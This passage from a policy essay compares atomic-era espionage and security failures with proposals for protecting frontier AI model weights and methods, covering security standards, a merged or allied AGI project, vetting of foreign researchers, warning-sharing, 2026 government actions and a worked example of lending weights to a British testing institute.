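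Such limits slow research, and the early American programme shows the harm done when information does not reach the people who need it. Britain sent the MAUD report to Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee. Briggs filed it and did not show it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley about the results. Ord attributes the large American commitment that followed to lobbying by Oliphant and Lawrence. Whatever Briggs's reasons were, an overly strict access rule can also keep results from scientists who need them.

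A rough calculation shows how much delay might be worth accepting. Aschenbrenner gives the example of security measures that slow a developer by 10 per cent, or a little over a month of progress a year. To justify that delay, the measures must cut the yearly chance of theft by about 40 percentage points if a theft would bring a rival three months closer, or by about 10 points if it would bring the rival a year closer. The best public models lead the best open ones by about three months on Sebastian Raschka's general comparison, and by four to seven months on the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Strict limits are therefore harder to justify for a model already on sale than for unreleased models or for methods that will stay useful for years. The calculation covers only the race with a rival, not the harm that criminals could do with stolen weights.

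Access limits also work better for model weights than for methods, because researchers have to discuss methods. Aschenbrenner suggests confining each breakthrough to the few dozen people who need it, but this would not have excluded Fuchs or Hall, who both worked on implosion.

### One minimum standard for equivalent secrets

Engelbert Broda took American reports from Cambridge, where they were easier to reach than in the United States. A common minimum security standard for everyone who held those reports would have addressed this weakness. The requirements would have to depend on what each party holds, regardless of what kind of organisation it is. Montreal did not need the same physical security as Los Alamos, but a foreign data centre that holds a complete model needs protection as good as the developer's own.

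Companies have little reason to adopt a high security standard alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes what RAND's top two security levels would probably mean for staff. Employees might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, answer questions about their finances, drug use and sexual preferences, and get permission to attend a conference abroad. Some of these rules could be illegal discrimination unless the government required them. Belfield expects them to hurt recruitment and slow research, and concludes that companies will accept them only if their competitors must too, with government help.

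*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such a standard for the United States. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff already work in contractors' factories to oversee production.

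The atomic record suggests some caution about what such a standard would measure. Los Alamos would have scored well on guards, censorship and fences, yet four spies worked there. The common clearance standard that Britain, Canada and the United States agreed on in 1951 did screen people, but there is little evidence that it stopped any spies.

A common minimum security standard would be more useful for AI than it would have been for the bomb, because a thief who wants any frontier model can look for the least protected developer. But the standard would not protect abilities that open models are about to match.

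### A single guarded project

Some people want to merge the leading Western efforts into one project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Part of their argument is that security depends on the least secure project. Several projects are unlikely to all reach the standard that one could, and each extra project adds people who could leak secrets. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the US government might not have to nationalise the companies. It could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industrial supplies, to take up so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether this would work is disputed.

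The Manhattan Project was itself merged and guarded, and its most damaging leaks came from the laboratory where it had concentrated its design work. Merging does not reduce the number of insiders. If five companies with 1,000 employees each merge into one project with the same people and screening, the chance that at least one employee is a spy does not change. But a spy may have access to more information. The difference could be small for weights, because each leading company already has a complete frontier model. It could be large for methods, because a spy at one company might learn only that company's methods, while a spy in a merged project with open discussions could learn those of all five.

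*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, finds it unclear how merging Western AGI projects would affect the overall risk of theft. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and more money and government help to do it. It would also attract stronger attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and could have more exposed people and buildings than the separate projects combined if it grew large enough. The government could instead require good security at several companies. Forethought thinks merging would do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would have a stronger motive to steal them. It leans against a merger, mainly because a single project would concentrate too much power.

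Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object more strongly in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They imagine a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily see and where Chinese nationals would make up a large share of the top researchers. They expect China would sabotage such a project before it could succeed.

The bomb designers had a practical reason to gather in one place, because implosion needed several kinds of expert at once. Frontier AI developers have less need to do so, since several companies have reached the frontier separately. The atomic case gives little support for merging these companies on security grounds alone, and a badly run central project could do more harm than good.

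### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the American government, its allies and private companies form a partnership to train the largest models. Allies would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They would also supply what the United States lacks, including the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that the most advanced chips depend on. Belfield ranks a purely national project first for security, the allied project second and private companies third, but prefers the allied project on most other grounds.

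Belfield identifies Fuchs as the figure behind American worries about letting allies in, and points out that several of the other atomic spies were American. To limit the risk, the partnership would keep its computers in the United States, and American security agencies would handle physical protection, computer security and staff vetting.

This arrangement would correct two of the wartime mistakes: the Americans took British clearances on trust, and a less careful allied laboratory held a second set of papers. It would not correct the failures of American screening, which let three of the four known spies into Los Alamos.

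One part of the plan would reopen the second of those gaps. Belfield suggests that the partnership might send a trained model's weights to licensed organisations in the member countries and monitor them, much as inspectors monitor nuclear power stations that receive enriched uranium. The comparison is weak on the most important point, which is detecting theft. An inspector can discover that uranium is missing by measuring what remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Letting allies use the model on computers in the United States, which Belfield also considers, would be safer.

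The partnership would need a firmer legal basis than the wartime one had. The Quebec Agreement required British consent before the bomb was used and gave Britain and Canada seats on a committee, so Belfield's claim that the Manhattan Project left them out of its decisions understates their role. But the Senate had never seen the agreement, and Congress ended most of the cooperation in 1946. A treaty that legislatures had debated and approved would be harder to drop than a private agreement between leaders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty for a project of this kind.

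### Excluding foreign partners and staff

The Fuchs case is also the main argument for keeping foreigners out. The British at Los Alamos had a much higher rate of known spies than the Americans, though that rate depends on Fuchs alone. A foreign researcher may also face pressures that a citizen does not. Hendrycks and his colleagues give the example of someone who works for an American AI company, visits an adversarial country, and has to reveal confidential research before officials will let them leave.

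Most of the atomic evidence weighs against excluding allies as a group. Six of the eleven known spies came through American screening, and at least five of those six were born in the United States. Excluding the whole British Mission would have slowed the work on implosion, while excluding Fuchs alone would have brought nearly all of the same security benefit.

Expelling someone can also help a rival more than a leak would. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, after unproven allegations of disloyalty. He then built missiles for the People's Republic of China. Enrico Fermi had expected Bruno Pontecorvo's talent to help the Russians in a similar way. Qian's is a single case, and a government with solid evidence of spying would still have to act on it. But his case shows that talented people keep their knowledge when they are removed from secret work.

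The damage would be much greater for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all these researchers would send their skills abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security good enough to stop a superpower would take years to build and cripple American competitiveness, so they would settle for stopping terrorists and insiders with ideological motives. Even citizens might leave if the rules became too strict. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup" instead.

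Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, recommend risk-based vetting, which they think would let American laboratories protect national security and keep recruiting the world's best researchers. Risk-based vetting fits the atomic record much better than excluding foreign researchers does. It would consider what a person can access and who could pressure them, and it would apply to citizens too. By that measure, George Koval, an American whose parents lived in the Soviet Union and whose job took him all over Oak Ridge, should have had one of the closest checks in the project.

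### Sharing warnings

Hendrycks and his colleagues want the American government to tell AI companies what it knows about foreign spying methods. They also want companies to tell one another and the government about incidents and suspicious staff, including the names of employees they have dismissed as serious security risks. Their model is the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, an existing American scheme for exchanging warnings about computer attacks.

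The atomic case includes several warnings that nobody connected with the right person. For example, the German list and the address book both named Fuchs, and the Army dismissed David Greenglass's brother-in-law. Each time, routinely comparing names or families might have led to an inquiry.

A scheme for sharing warnings would also need to require the recipient to reply within a fixed time and say what it had done, because a recipient may not act on a warning. British security did not follow up the FBI's letters about Pontecorvo in 1943, and officials who knew about Broda's and Hiskey's politics left them in place.

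Warnings can also be wrong, and a shared list of suspects could easily turn into a blacklist. A court dismissed the charges against Israel Halperin, the owner of the address book. If the scheme covered people, they would need a way to see and challenge the information shared about them. The danger is greater among AI companies than it was among wartime governments, because companies compete for the same staff and could use a warning to stop someone from joining a rival. Current employment law would restrict much of this, but Hendrycks and his colleagues want to loosen the rules on background checks.

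Warnings about technical breaches raise fewer of these problems and may be more useful. The group that got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview used information from a breach at Mercor, a different supplier. If Mercor's customers had known exactly what had leaked, they could have changed anything the leak would help an intruder guess. The Manhattan Project had no close equivalent, since its spies seldom needed one site's secrets to get into another.

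### What governments and companies did in 2026

The steps governments and companies took in 2026 come closest to a minimum standard. In June the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a new process involving the White House and AI companies were confidential. In October the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system. The unanswered questions included which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. An unpublished standard is of limited use for a system with many holders, because a foreign host or a small vendor can't meet requirements it has never seen.

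*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. This again resembles a minimum standard, and the auditors bring it closer to the first proposal, since outsiders would no longer have to rely entirely on a company's word. However, standards for controlling models don't necessarily protect them from theft. The auditors' staff will also be new insiders who need to be checked.

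In September the White House briefly tried exclusion when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. The explanation quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "Because they're American companies", which had nothing to do with how carefully the institute checked its staff. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. By 11 October the administration had dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the *Telegraph*.

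*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers have also begun to hire from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign states. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. Such hiring comes closest to sharing warnings, but is only a partial substitute because former officers can't bring their agencies' files with their experience. None of these steps would merge the companies' work or create an allied project.

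### A worked case: lending weights to a foreign tester

Suppose an American developer wants the AI Security Institute to test a model before release, and some of the tests require the weights themselves. For example, the testers might want to retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. No developer is publicly known to have lent the institute its weights for this, but Belfield expects that independent testing may sometimes require such a loan.

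The developer would first have to ask the American government, given what happened in September and the uncertainty about the unpublished framework. Then it would need to settle who clears the testers. The institute is part of a British ministry, so the British government would presumably vet its staff. In 1943 the Americans would have accepted that vetting without asking for more. In this case, the British government would also give the names to the American government, which would search its own files. Searching for ten people is a small job, and a similar search in 1947 would very probably have exposed Fuchs's Communist past.

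For each tester, the British would add a page stating what they checked, when, and which doubts they decided to accept. The page should go to American officials rather than to the company, because it may contain private or secret information that the company has no right to see. The company would learn only whether it could admit the person and on what conditions. The approval would cover one model and one set of tests, so it could not carry over to more sensitive work as Fuchs's approval did.

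The developer then decides what the testers can access. They need the model but not its training methods, so the developer can withhold the methods, as Groves withheld implosion from Montreal. The weights should stay on a sealed machine that the developer supplies, and two people should have to approve any direct access. The developer can also limit the speed of the machine's outgoing connection so that copying the weights would take longer than the loan lasts.

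Some invented figures show how much these choices matter. Assume that 50 of the developer's employees have access to the weights and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year. Assume also that a well-checked tester is as likely to leak as an employee, that a poorly checked one is ten times as likely, and that each person acts independently.

| Who can reach the weights | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
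|---|---|
| The developer's 50 employees | 4.9% |
| The employees and ten well-checked testers | 5.8% |
| The employees and ten poorly checked testers | 14.0% |
| The employees and only two of the poorly checked testers | 6.8% |

On these figures, giving only two of the ten testers access to the weights removes most of the extra risk from poor checks. This is useful because the developer can control access itself but has to rely on two governments for the checks.

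Finally, the agreement has to say who must be told about doubts about a tester. In 1944 MI5 decided that the Americans did not need to know about Fuchs's politics. British officials would have to report any new or unresolved doubt to their American counterparts within a day, even if they thought it unimportant. The Americans would alert a named security officer at the developer, who could suspend the tester's access without deciding whether the tester had done anything wrong. The tester would have a chance to respond. If the model itself misbehaved, the institute would also have to report it at once and share its transcripts.

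Britain might find these terms intrusive, but it would struggle to refuse them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Groves had similar leverage in 1943 and did not use it. The developer would also lose out if the testing stopped, since the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. If the two sides can't agree, the testers could query the model on the developer's computers and give up the tests that need the weights.

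Even if everyone followed these rules, a tester with a clean record could decide to steal the weights after the loan began, much as Hall turned to spying after about nine months at Los Alamos. The developer would then have to rely on the sealed machine, the second person's approval and the slow connection.
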